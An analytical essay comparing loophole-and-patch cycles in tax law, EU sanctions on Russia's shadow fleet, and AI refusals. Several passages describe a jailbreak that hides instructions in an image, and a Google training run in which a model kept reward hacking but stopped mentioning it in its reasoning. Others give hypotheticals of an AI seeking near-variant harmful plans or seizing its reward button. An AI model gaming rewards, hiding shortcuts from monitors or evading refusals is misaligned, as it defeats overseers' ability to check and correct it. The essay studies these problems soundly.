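# Patch cycles in tax law, sanctions and AI refusals: does closing loopholes one at a time ever end?

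## Rules, loopholes and two kinds of fix

In a patch cycle, someone finds a way around a rule, the rule-maker changes the rule to block it, and the people who profited from the first way look for another. The change is called a patch, after the software term for a small repair to a program already in use. Tax legislatures, sanctions authorities and AI developers all put considerable work into patches. It is far from obvious that this work ever ends the cycle, and that depends partly on which kind of patch they choose.

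In tax, a legislature writes the rules, a tax authority and the courts interpret them, and the evaders are taxpayers with good advisers. American hedge funds, which are private investment pools for wealthy clients, are a typical case. They trade so often that their profits count mostly as short-term gains, which are taxed at a higher rate than gains from assets held for over a year. Some investors therefore replaced their stakes in the funds with contracts whose value tracked the funds, and held the contracts long enough to pay the lower rate. Congress responded with Section 1260 of the tax code, which treats such gains as short-term. *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* (Brennan and Schizer, 2024) reports that taxpayers then planned around the statute, and that a lawsuit over one such plan, begun in 2019, was still pending five years later with billions of dollars at stake. Rounds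 in tax law often last years, but rulings by the tax authority can be much faster. When Congress capped the deduction for property tax in 2017, some taxpayers tried to prepay the next year's bill, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled out most such prepayments before the year ended, as the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *Hacking the Tax Code* on his blog, Schneier on Security.

Sanctions are bans on trade or finance that one or more governments impose to put pressure on another. The evaders are the target state and the traders, shipowners and banks that earn money by serving it. Russia sells much of its oil through a "shadow fleet" of tankers with obscure owners and insurers, and the European Union's usual patch is to add more of those ships to a list. Listed ships may not enter EU ports or receive services (FleetLeaks, *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet Amid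 On*, 2026). The EU added 41 ships in July 2026 (Schuler, *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*, 2026). The member states had taken nearly two months to agree on that package (The Maritime Executive, *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*), and they adopted another round in November.

The developer of an AI model makes the rule. It trains a language model (a program that answers in ordinary text) to refuse certain requests, and it may add filters, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Users evade the rule by writing jailbreaks, which are inputs, or series of inputs, that make a model give help its refusal policy forbids. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a Microsoft team that attacks AI products to find their weaknesses before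 outsiders do. One model the team tested usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the team laid the malicious instructions over a picture. The developer can patch such a loophole by training the model further on attacks that worked, or by adding a new filter. Neither fix needs a vote in parliament, so a round of evasion and patching can be over in days or weeks.

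### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is a course of action that defeats a rule's purpose but that the rule permits or fails to catch. Three other things resemble loopholes but need different treatment.

Open violation differs from using a loophole. A captain who takes a listed tanker into an EU port under a false name breaks the rule, while a trader who moves the same oil on a tanker that nobody has listed yet uses a loophole. The American banking economist Edward Kane draws this distinction in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012), where an avoider obeys the words of a command but frustrates its intent, and an evader disobeys it. Tax lawyers use the two words the same way, but in sanctions and computer security "evasion" covers both. A violation calls for enforcing the existing rule, while a loophole calls for a new one. Jailbreaks count as loopholes because, although the developer's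 written policy forbids the help, the training and filters that are supposed to put the policy into effect fail.

Honest errors can be costly and slow to repair, but no adversary is looking for the next one, so a single good repair can end the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish users who attack a model on purpose from ordinary users who set off harmful output by accident, and they think the accidental failure is probably worse. In tax law, a drafting error in the 2017 American tax act classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could exploit it.

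It is hardest to distinguish a loophole from a benefit that the rule-maker intended. The same 2017 law contained a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships. Anyone who uses it does what Congress provided for, however poor the policy. But lobbyists help to write such provisions, and Kane observes that the industries concerned come to treat many loopholes as entitlements. The distinction also becomes less clear with time. Kane's example is a network that splits one large deposit among many American banks, so that a single customer could have as much as $50 million covered by federal deposit insurance, far above the legal limit per bank. More than 3,000 institutions had joined, and in his view use on that scale works like a squatter's right, because officials hesitate to undo a practice that is already so common. Whether something is a loophole therefore depends on a judgement about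 the rule's purpose, which people with money at stake will dispute.

### A scale with four steps

An enumerative fix lists the forbidden transactions, ships, firms, prompts or behaviours. A structural fix removes the gain, means or opening that a whole family of evasions depends on. Most real patches fall between the two, and a four-step scale is enough to place them.

| Step | Tax | Sanctions | AI refusals |
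|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the instance | Disallow one marketed shelter by name | List one tanker | Train the model to refuse one known jailbreak |
| 2. Block the class | Treat gains on contracts that mimic a hedge-fund stake as short-term | Ban every tanker above a certain age | Block every request in a certain code |
| 3. Apply a standard that looks to purpose | Deny the benefit of any deal that makes no sense apart from the tax saving | Forbid anyone to take part knowingly in a scheme to get round the sanctions | Have the model judge whether its answer would really help someone to do harm |
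| 4. Remove the gain or the means | Tax all investment gains every year at market value | Deprive the trade of ships, insurance or buyers | Keep the dangerous knowledge, or the system an attacker wants to reach, out of the model's range |

Each step changes what the evader still has to do. If a rule bans one instance, the evader can switch to another ship or another wording. If it bans a class, the evader needs a different kind of ship or wording. Under a purpose standard, the evader needs a credible innocent explanation. The fourth step removes the gain or the evader's access to it.

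*The Law of Two Prices* (2019), by the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, gives the reason for treating the last step as different in kind. It considers a share that carries a regulatory cost and an economically equivalent derivative, a contract tied to the share's value, that does not. In an ordinary market, traders would buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one until the prices met. Here a price gap remains for as long as the regulatory costs differ. The first three steps make that gap harder to exploit, but only the fourth closes it.

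The fourth step is still not the obvious choice. Brennan and Schizer grant that a tax on yearly changes in market value, or a tax on consumption instead of income, could in principle end the unequal treatment of similar investments. Both face administrative and political problems, so Congress keeps making narrower repairs. Sometimes a rule-maker can combine a narrow repair with a broader one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI video service ran an outdated component that could let an attacker reach the company's internal systems with a doctored video file. The service's engineers updated the component, which fixed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation would protect the internal systems against flaws in the component that nobody has found yet.

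The breadth of a fix is a poor guide to its place on the scale, as one borderline case shows. In the early 1980s American law restricted companies that owned a bank, and defined a bank as a firm that both took demand deposits (money that customers can withdraw at any time) and made commercial loans. Companies bought banks and dropped one of the two activities, creating what people called a "nonbank bank". Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, describes how the Federal Reserve responded in December 1983. It expanded the definition of "commercial loans" to include sales of federal funds, loans to brokers and purchases of commercial paper, among other things, and the definition of "demand deposits" to include a newer kind of interest-bearing account. The change was sweeping, but the new definition was still a list, and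 Kane points out that an owner could escape it by narrowing the business again, for instance to consumer and mortgage loans.

A formula doesn't make a fix structural either. Tax officials have begun to use "delta", which measures how much a contract's value changes when the price of the underlying asset changes by a dollar, to decide whether holding the contract amounts to owning the asset. Brennan and Schizer show that a planner can beat this test by adding a contingency that has little effect on the deal as a whole, such as a clause that ends the investment if the price reaches a set level. They propose comparing the total value of the two positions, which is harder to alter with such a clause. Their test still belongs around the second and third steps, because anyone who passes it still gets the lower tax rate.

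Recent EU sanctions are mixed in another way. FleetLeaks' *EU Toughens Russia Sanctions with Latest Packages* (2026) reports that the July 2026 package widened the listing criteria to include vessels that refuel other ships or transfer cargo at sea. The criteria describe a class, but the ban applies to a ship only once the EU has named it. Schuler's *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (2026) reports that November's measures targeted the fleet's owners, managers, insurers and financial networks. Many voyages rely on insurance, so targeting insurers is a move towards the fourth step. How far it goes depends on how easily a new insurer can replace a banned one. If replacement is quick and easy, the EU will have to keep adding insurers to a list, as it does with ships.

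A filter trained on examples falls between the two kinds of fix. It is trained on a list of forbidden and permitted requests, but it also reacts to requests that resemble those on the list, and only tests can show how close the resemblance must be. The same is true when a developer trains refusals into the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Microsoft model whose safety training was entirely in English, and its refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. In the picture attack on a different model, however, refusals that worked for typed text often failed for text in an image.

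A list of what is allowed works almost like a structural fix. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, recommends that AI systems work within approved categories of action, because banning known bad actions leads to near variants that the ban just misses. By default, a list of approved actions blocks new tricks, but it also blocks every legitimate new action.

### How to tell whether a cycle is ending

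Four quantities show where a patch cycle is heading: the money and effort an evader spends per successful evasion, including on failed attempts; the amount of harm the rules still fail to prevent; the length of the rule book; and the number of false positives, which are legitimate transactions, shipments or requests that the rules block by mistake.

A cycle converges when each successful evasion takes more effort or money than the last and does less harm, until few or none are worth attempting. It escalates when both sides put more into each round but the harm does not fall. An escalating cycle would probably also keep adding rules and false positives. Brennan and Schizer see something close to this in narrow tax reforms, many of which complicate the law and catch unwary taxpayers while well-advised ones adjust their plans and keep avoiding tax.

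The rule book is the easiest of the four to count and the least informative. By December 2026 the EU had listed 677 ships and the United Kingdom 655, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*, though a few weeks earlier an EU commissioner had put the EU's figure at over 690. Those totals would look the same whether the authorities were running out of ships to list or Russia was finding new ones just as fast. A better indicator in the same article is the French defence minister's estimate that the fleet still carries about 80% of Russia's oil exports, although it could be doing so at a lower profit. The commissioner also said that sanctions had cost Russia more than a trillion euros, but that is a total for the whole economy over several years. To show convergence, the extra cost of getting one more cargo to a buyer would have to be rising.

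Some cycles neither converge nor escalate. In steady attrition, the cycle never ends, but evasion stays expensive, so harm remains low as long as the defender keeps up the work. Bullwinkel and colleagues think AI security should aim for this. They argue that securing AI systems will never be complete, citing a theoretical result that a long enough prompt can draw out any output a language model has some chance of producing. But a defender can raise the cost of an attack above what the attacker stands to gain. Their example is the buffer overflow, a flaw in which over-long input spills into parts of a computer's memory where it does not belong. Buffer overflows were a widespread problem in the early 2000s, and engineers have since contained them without eliminating them. AI had not reached that position when they wrote, since most models were still cheap to jailbreak.

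Attrition and escalation are easy to confuse because both involve continual patching, but they differ in how much harm remains. Who still gets through also matters. A defence that stops everyone except a well-funded government may be a success for a tax authority but a failure for an AI developer worried about weapons.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The first general account of such cycles came from banking. Kane set it out in *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), an article opposing government steering of credit, and developed it over the following decades as the "regulatory dialectic". The term comes from Hegel's sequence of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance is the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the next round's thesis. Each side pursues its own aims based on what it expects the other to do, and responds with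 a lag.

The prediction depends on how long each side takes to respond. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), Kane assumed that bank managers adapt more efficiently, on average, than the managers of several competing agencies. Under that assumption, when technology and markets change faster, banks respond sooner and agencies later, and innovation can overwhelm the traditional rules. By 2012 he was describing the process as a game with "no stationary equilibrium", in which avoidance is quick and re-regulation usually takes considerable time.

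Kane's 1984 paper gives a condition for when a rule holds. Suppose a rule keeps two financial services in separate firms. Let J be the cost of producing both services in one firm, S the cost of producing them separately, and A the cost of the cheapest way round the rule. The rule holds as long as J + A is greater than S. In Kane's example, J is 8, A is 3 and S is 10. Combining the services would cost 11 including avoidance, so firms stay specialised. Then new technology lowers J to 7 and A to 2. The total falls to 9, and the rule fails even though its wording hasn't changed. Society is no better off, because administration still costs 3 and the 2 it used to lose in forgone savings now goes on avoidance.

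Quantitative evidence on individual banks and funds came much later, in *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds* (Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues, 2024), which follows one cycle from 1988 to 2016. American banks could not pay interest on business customers' demand deposits, while money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, paid market rates. So banks sponsored funds of their own. Bank-sponsored funds' share of the market for prime institutional funds, one large type, rose from 0.7% in 1987 to half about a decade later, and banks with more business deposits to lose were more likely to enter. In 2008 investors rushed to withdraw their money and the government stepped in. New rules then made sponsorship more expensive for banks. Congress also made a structural fix by repealing the ban on interest. Bank-sponsored assets fell from over $600 billion in 2009 to $51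 billion at the end of 2016, while money moved into government funds, which the later reforms exempted.

The study supports Kane, but it counts a bank's closing of its fund as a new circumvention, though closing could equally be called compliance. A theory that fits both readings is hard to refute. The comparison between sponsors is a stricter test, because the pattern it found might not have appeared. From 2010 to 2013, when the new rules affected banks, bank-sponsored funds were more likely to close than others. From 2014 to 2016, when the reforms affected investors in all such funds, there was no difference.

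The study leaves open whether the process must go on forever. Under Kane's inequality, a rule can last indefinitely if avoiding it stays expensive enough. His pessimism also depends on assuming that technology keeps making avoidance cheaper and that regulators stay slower than the firms they regulate. Both assumptions were reasonable for American banking in 1981, but they may not hold to the same degree elsewhere. An AI developer can retrain a model much faster than the EU can agree on a list of ships to sanction, though an attacker can try another prompt within seconds.

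## Why a blocked strategy returns in a near variant

Kane's inequality depends on the cost of the cheapest way round a rule, but it doesn't explain why that way is so often a slight alteration of what the rule has just forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy* offers an explanation that concerns AI systems but needs no assumptions about banks or people. Suppose a method of choosing ranks option X first, and someone adds a penalty to exclude X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. This can happen without any preference for staying close to X, because options that resemble X share most of the features that made X score well, and so tend to score well too.

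The article illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any plan that includes this. The AI switches to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the official schedule. It starts planning research into a drug that isn't on the schedule, and they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. Next it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin by choice. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to helping landladies. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of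 their own opiates.

The AI first ranks plans by a function U₁, and people object to its best available plan, X₁. They design a penalty P₁, so the AI now ranks plans by U₂ = U₁ − P₁. The best plan under U₂ looks acceptable for a while. Then the AI becomes able to conceive of more plans, and the best of the larger set, X₂, is a close variant of X₁ that P₁ doesn't cover. Because the set of plans grows between patches, a patch can pass every test at first and still fail later.

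### The three premises

A blocked strategy X returns as a near variant X′ only if the agent is searching for whatever serves its goal. The agent may choose actions for their consequences, or it may search with less foresight and find X′ by chance after losing X, because both pass the same test. Without a search, a patch can hold, as it would when correcting an honest drafting error.

The second premise is that there are too many options for anyone to describe all the near variants of a blocked one. The premise fails in tic-tac-toe. If a program is banned from playing in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works almost like the centre. A ban on heroin, by contrast, leaves many near variants, because chemistry and human institutions offer a huge number of other ways to produce the same effect.

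Corporate finance leaves room for many near variants because a continuous range of contracts lies between a plain loan and a plain share, each with some features of both. An American company can usually deduct the interest it pays on debt but not the dividends it pays on shares, so it gains if the tax authority treats its shares as debt. The Internal Revenue Service proposed regulations to separate debt from shares, then withdrew them in 1983 because it feared that aggressive planners would get round them, according to *When the IRS Prefers Not to* (2017), an article on the tax treatment of derivatives.

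Finally, the rule-maker must lack a complete statement of the goal. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to list the good ones, so the second premise holds there. But the rules define exactly which final positions are wins, so a program that searches for those doesn't need endless patches to tell it which positions are good. However, a complete goal helps only if the program searches competently enough to use it. The article describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

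Outside games, complete statements are rare. The boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is enormously complicated, and people can describe it with the single word "poisonous" only because they already share so much knowledge about what the word covers. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in some weird worthless way" has the same defect. It sounds short, but whoever receives it would need most of human values to follow it.

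Eurisko, a program built by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, went through one such cycle in the early 1980s while designing fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so they could change places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed this swap from 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a ship sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

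A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy* agrees that designs combining a goal with penalties look doomed, but takes this as a reason not to build systems that maximise a written-down goal. The author replies that agents designed around human approval would probably end up maximising something over a rich space of options too. Either way, only an AI developer can use the commenter's advice, and only for the model's own conduct, because Congress can't redesign taxpayers to stop looking for savings and a developer can't redesign the people who write jailbreaks.

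### Learning the lesson from several patches

Another objection is that each patch need not stand alone, even though there are too many options to list. A cleaning robot in a hurry might knock over a white vase, then break a blue one after its owner forbids it to break white vases. After bans on blue, red and black vases, the owner could go on adding colours, or the robot could treat the bans as examples, work out what they have in common, and stop breaking vases. Even the first ban requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Image-recognition systems already generalise well to new pictures, so the proposal isn't far-fetched.

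Teaching a general rule through individual bans requires, among other things, examples that vary along every dimension that matters. Bans on vases of five colours may teach a robot about vases, but they are unlikely to teach it about sleeping cats. *Nearest unblocked strategy* expresses doubt that any set of examples people could assemble would cover all the dimensions of a rich domain, and predicts that the problem will return whenever the range of options widens.

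The intended lesson also has to be the easiest one to learn from the examples. Simplicity helps when the lesson is "Don't break vases", which is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that reward comes from the button, rather than from the behaviour they meant to encourage. A capable system that learned this would have reason to seize the button or manipulate the people near it.

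The learner also has to act on the lesson. A tax adviser who reads three anti-avoidance rules usually understands what they have in common, but then designs a fourth scheme. In tax and sanctions, a court or an official therefore has to generalise by applying the purpose of the earlier rules to a new case. An AI developer can try to train the model both to understand the lesson and to act on it. The results so far are mixed, as Microsoft's tests with foreign languages and with text in pictures showed.

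### When the nearest variant costs too much

A narrow patch can succeed even if all three premises hold, because the best option left may still be worse than obeying the rule. The legal scholar David Schizer developed this point in *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning* (2001), which uses "frictions" to mean constraints on tax planning that come from outside tax law, such as transaction costs and financial accounting. Taxpayers will tweak a deal to sidestep a narrow reform unless the tweak runs into a friction that costs more than the tax it would save.

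As evidence, Schizer compares two rules with the same statutory language. Section 1259 of the American tax code targets investors who use derivatives to shed the risk of an asset that has gained value without formally selling it. Section 1260 covers contracts that mimic a stake in a hedge fund. A taxpayer could in theory escape either rule by accepting a modest change in economic return. Taxpayers often did so under Section 1259 but rarely under Section 1260, because securities dealers could not supply the contract needed to escape it. Since the wording was the same, it can't explain the difference. The friction did not close every route, though, as the lawsuit over Section 1260 shows.

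*Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging* (Gentry and Schizer, 2002) measures one friction. An investor who wants to protect a large shareholding against a fall in price without selling it can issue exchangeable securities, which trade publicly and whose value depends on those shares. The issuer has to announce the offering in advance and carry it out all at once, and the share price drops by almost 4% before the protection is in place. Gentry and Schizer think this cost, which applies only to the public route, helps explain why taxpayers might prefer private contracts with derivatives dealers. A friction that affects only one option pushes taxpayers toward similar ones, just as a narrow patch does.

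The former Swedish inheritance tax is at the other extreme. Heirs could lower the bill by passing part of their inheritance on to their own children, and *Taxes, frictions and asset shifting* found strong and precise responses in their use of this option. It estimates that the frictions were small and associates the response with an abundant supply of cheap legal advice.

Frictions determine the course of a patch cycle, as an example with invented numbers shows. A tax scheme is worth 100 to a taxpayer after all costs, and two near variants are worth 95 and 90. The next variant is worth only 30 because it requires the taxpayer to take a real business risk. Complying with the law is worth 35.

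| Patches in force | Best option left | Worth | Advantage over compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original scheme | 100 | 65 |
| One | First variant | 95 | 60 |
| Two | Second variant | 90 | 55 |
| Three | Compliance | 35 | 0 |

The first two patches cost the taxpayer 10 between them, while the third takes away 55 and ends the evasion. The third need not be better drafted than the others. It ends the evasion because the cheap variants have run out, so the failure of earlier patches is weak evidence about the next one. Real rule-makers seldom know how many cheap variants remain, but a legislature that did could have blocked all three profitable versions at once and ignored the risky one. Schizer likewise concludes that the law doesn't have to block a transaction that a friction already blocks. Brennan and Schizer's later proposal allows for this by making commercial impracticality one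 of the grounds on which its preliminary filters would exempt a transaction from closer scrutiny.

A friction can also be slightly too weak to stop evasion. Suppose the risky variant would be worth 90 without its risk, and bearing the risk costs 60. If a new kind of insurance cuts that cost to 50, the variant becomes worth 40. That is 5 more than compliance, so the taxpayer bears the cost of 50 and resumes the evasion, much as in Kane's banking example.

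The legal scholar Leigh Osofsky explains in *Who's Naughty and Who's Nice?* (2013) why economists dislike this outcome. When a taxpayer pays a tax, the money goes to the government and society as a whole is no poorer. When a taxpayer bears a cost to avoid the tax, nobody receives what the taxpayer loses. Osofsky describes a company that can save $500 million in tax by taking on an undesirable business risk. On the standard view, the risk is a good friction if it makes the company drop the scheme and a bad one if the company goes ahead anyway, so a friction slightly too weak to stop the scheme does more damage than none at all.

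Osofsky adds that a friction has to burden people who are planning around the tax more than everyone else, as well as deter them. Flexible spending accounts let American employees set aside untaxed pay for certain expenses, but they lose whatever they don't use in time. This rule may deter tax planning, but it costs unsophisticated savers and people in low tax brackets the most. Uncertainty about the law, which scholars often recommend as a deterrent, doesn't single out tax planners. In a patch cycle, a badly aimed friction works much like a false positive, because it burdens people who weren't trying to get around the rule.

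### Four kinds of optimizer

Searches for a way around the same rule can differ greatly. A wealthy taxpayer pays advisers to search, and they can spread the cost by selling one successful variant to many clients. Failure is expensive because the taxpayer may owe back taxes, penalties and legal fees. But the taxpayer always has a tolerable alternative, which is to pay the tax. Frictions therefore have a good chance of deterring taxpayers, unless advice is as cheap and the variant as easy as in Sweden.

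A state under sanctions may have no tolerable alternative to evasion. Compliance can mean giving up a war or a weapons programme, and its government may accept almost any trading loss to avoid that. In the invented example, suppose that compliance is worth 10 instead of 35. The third patch then leaves the risky variant, at 30, as the best option, so evasion becomes less rewarding but continues. But the state depends on shipowners, traders and banks that work for profit and have other customers. An obstacle too small to change the government's mind might still drive away the people who carry its oil.

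Jailbreakers are a loose group. Some want harmful help, while others are curious or want to show off. They risk little by searching, since a failed attempt usually leads to nothing worse than a refusal or a lost account. Many would give up after an hour of failure, but friction that deters them protects the developer less than it seems to, because one person can persist and post the result for everyone to copy.

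When a model is being trained, the training process itself does the searching. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps, each of which tends to raise its score, and the model need not intend anything. Because the steps are small, training is especially likely to arrive at a near variant of whatever scored well before. The developer has an advantage over legislatures because it sets the score and can change the reward for a shortcut, but it can also penalise the wrong thing.

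Google described such a case in October 2026. In a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

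Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of terms related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. By this rough estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the model seems mostly to have written less about what it was doing.

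In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The pattern closely fits the nearest-unblocked argument. The shortcut still raised the score and the penalty applied to talking about it, so the easiest adjustment was to stop talking about it. In Schizer's terms, there was hardly any friction between the blocked behaviour and this near variant.

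*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, as one would expect if training had taught them a general lesson. This evidence would be stronger if the testers had judged cheating by what the models did. In Google's run, anyone judging by the models' own reasoning would have seen an improvement while the shortcuts were becoming more common.

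## Conditions under which patching comes to an end

The argument about near variants explains why the next evasion tends to resemble the last one, but not how many more will follow. That depends on how many loopholes exist, how fast each side finds them, and how much the defender learns from each. Software engineers, learning theorists and game theorists have models that give exact answers, under assumptions precise enough to check against tax, sanctions and AI. All of these models leave out frictions, such as the money and effort that evasion takes, so a real cycle may end sooner than they imply.

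### A fixed stock of flaws

Suppose a program contains N flaws and people use it for t hours. Each flaw causes failures at random, at its own average rate, and programmers remove it permanently as soon as it causes one. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* that after t hours the expected rate of further failures is at most N/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. The bound holds whatever the flaws' individual rates are, which is useful because nobody knows them in advance.

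The proof starts with a single flaw that causes failures at rate λ and is removed after the first one. The probability that it causes no failure in t hours, and so is still present, is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt). This is tiny for a flaw with a very high rate, which someone has almost certainly found by then, and for a flaw with a very low one, which hardly ever causes a failure. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which equals zero when λ = 1/t. The contribution then reaches its maximum of 1/(e·t), so N flaws contribute at most N/(e·t) in total.

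With 100 flaws and 1,000 hours of use, the bound is 100/2,718, or about 0.037 failures an hour, which is one every 27 hours. In the worst case, each flaw causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average. About 37 of the 100 flaws would then remain after the first 1,000 hours, and together they would cause about 37 failures per 1,000 hours.

So patching does converge under these assumptions, but slowly. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many hours, and the bound never reaches zero. The 1996 paper reports that the bound appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data, although data can fit an upper limit more easily than a precise forecast.

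The model applies to a patch cycle if loopholes take the place of flaws, successful evasions the place of failures, and hours of searching the place of hours of use. The effect of faster attackers depends on when they speed up and whether the defender sees what they find. If they search ten times faster from the outset and the defender patches every loophole they use, then after 1,000 hours on the clock they have done 10,000 hours' worth of searching. This lowers the bound to 0.0037 successes per hour of search. But they fit ten hours of search into each hour on the clock, so the bound is still 0.037 successes per clock hour. The extra speed doesn't change this bound because each success leads the defender to close a loophole.

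If the attackers speed up only after the first 1,000 hours, the bound jumps to 0.37 successes an hour and takes another 900 hours to fall to 0.037. The security engineer Ross Anderson gives an example of such a jump from pay television in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In the early 1990s Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, put considerable energy into breaking the system.

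Attackers who keep their discoveries secret do lasting damage because the defender can rely only on its own testing. Attackers who search ten times faster then succeed ten times as often until the defender has done ten times as much testing.

Slow repairs have a similar effect. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) shows that if programmers remove a flaw only after it has caused d failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes d times as large. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it. In the example, that delay would raise the bound from one failure every 27 hours to one every 3.4 hours.

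Faulty patches add to the number of flaws that need fixing. If one patch in five creates a new flaw, the original 100 flaws lead to about 125 in all (100 + 20 + 4 and so on), and patching still comes to an end. If each patch creates one new flaw on average, the number of flaws left to fix never shrinks.

New capabilities can keep a cycle going even if every patch is perfect. Suppose a developer adds features containing 100 new flaws every 1,000 hours. Once the tenth batch has been searched for 1,000 hours, the first has been searched for 10,000. The bound for all ten together is then about 0.11 failures an hour, or one every nine hours. That is about three times the bound after the first 1,000 hours, and it keeps rising slowly as more batches are added. Anderson likewise expects software to settle into a rough equilibrium in which each round of new code offsets the repairs made since the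 last.

The assumption that the stock of loopholes is fixed is the one most likely to fail in practice, because bankers invent new contracts, traders buy new ships, and AI developers give their models new abilities. For instance, the picture attack that Microsoft's team used was possible only because the model could read images.

### Why attackers have the better odds

Anderson bases a general result in his paper on the fact that speed cancels out. He asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Publication makes flaws easier for both sides to find, and in the long run it helps them equally. The result holds only if there are many flaws, they are independent of one another, people find them at random, and programmers fix them at once.

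Even with equal help, an attacker can have better odds than a defender, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, imagines a product with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with a small team tests for 10,000 hours a year and finds ten flaws. A defender with government resources tests for 100 million hours a year and finds 100,000. Yet the defender has only a 10% chance of having found any particular one of the attacker's ten, and practically no chance of having found them all. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the defender would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 46 years at the same pace.

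The way to end patching is to treat flaws as connected and fix many of them together. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, suggests that a single fix, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), might remove a large share of the dangerous flaws at once. Developers could also make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its flaws, but he doubted that the big software companies would do this, because it would make applications harder to write. In his 2020 chapter, he adds that if 90% of a product's vulnerabilities are stack overflows, a kind of buffer overflow, and the compiler traps them, then for the purposes of the model there was perhaps only one vulnerability. A structural fix like this reduces N, the number of separate flaws in the model, while an enumerative fix removes them one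 at a time. The compiler fix still took years and remains incomplete.

Links between flaws can also help attackers. Banks use special processors to protect the PINs of cash machine customers, and few people outside the payment industry took any notice of these devices until researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and Anderson judges that the attacks made the technology largely ineffective. In the model, removing one flaw doesn't affect how quickly people find the others, but an adaptive attacker who has just exploited one flaw will look for related ones.

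### What happened to the flaws in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether patching reduces the number of flaws left in real software. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the version that introduced it. This let them track the 87 flaws present from the start separately from the 53 introduced later.

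Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, and about a third were estimated, using a statistical model, to be still undiscovered at the end. Models with an exponential decline, in which the rate halves at regular intervals, didn't fit the data. The poor fit is consistent with Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, which declines much more slowly.

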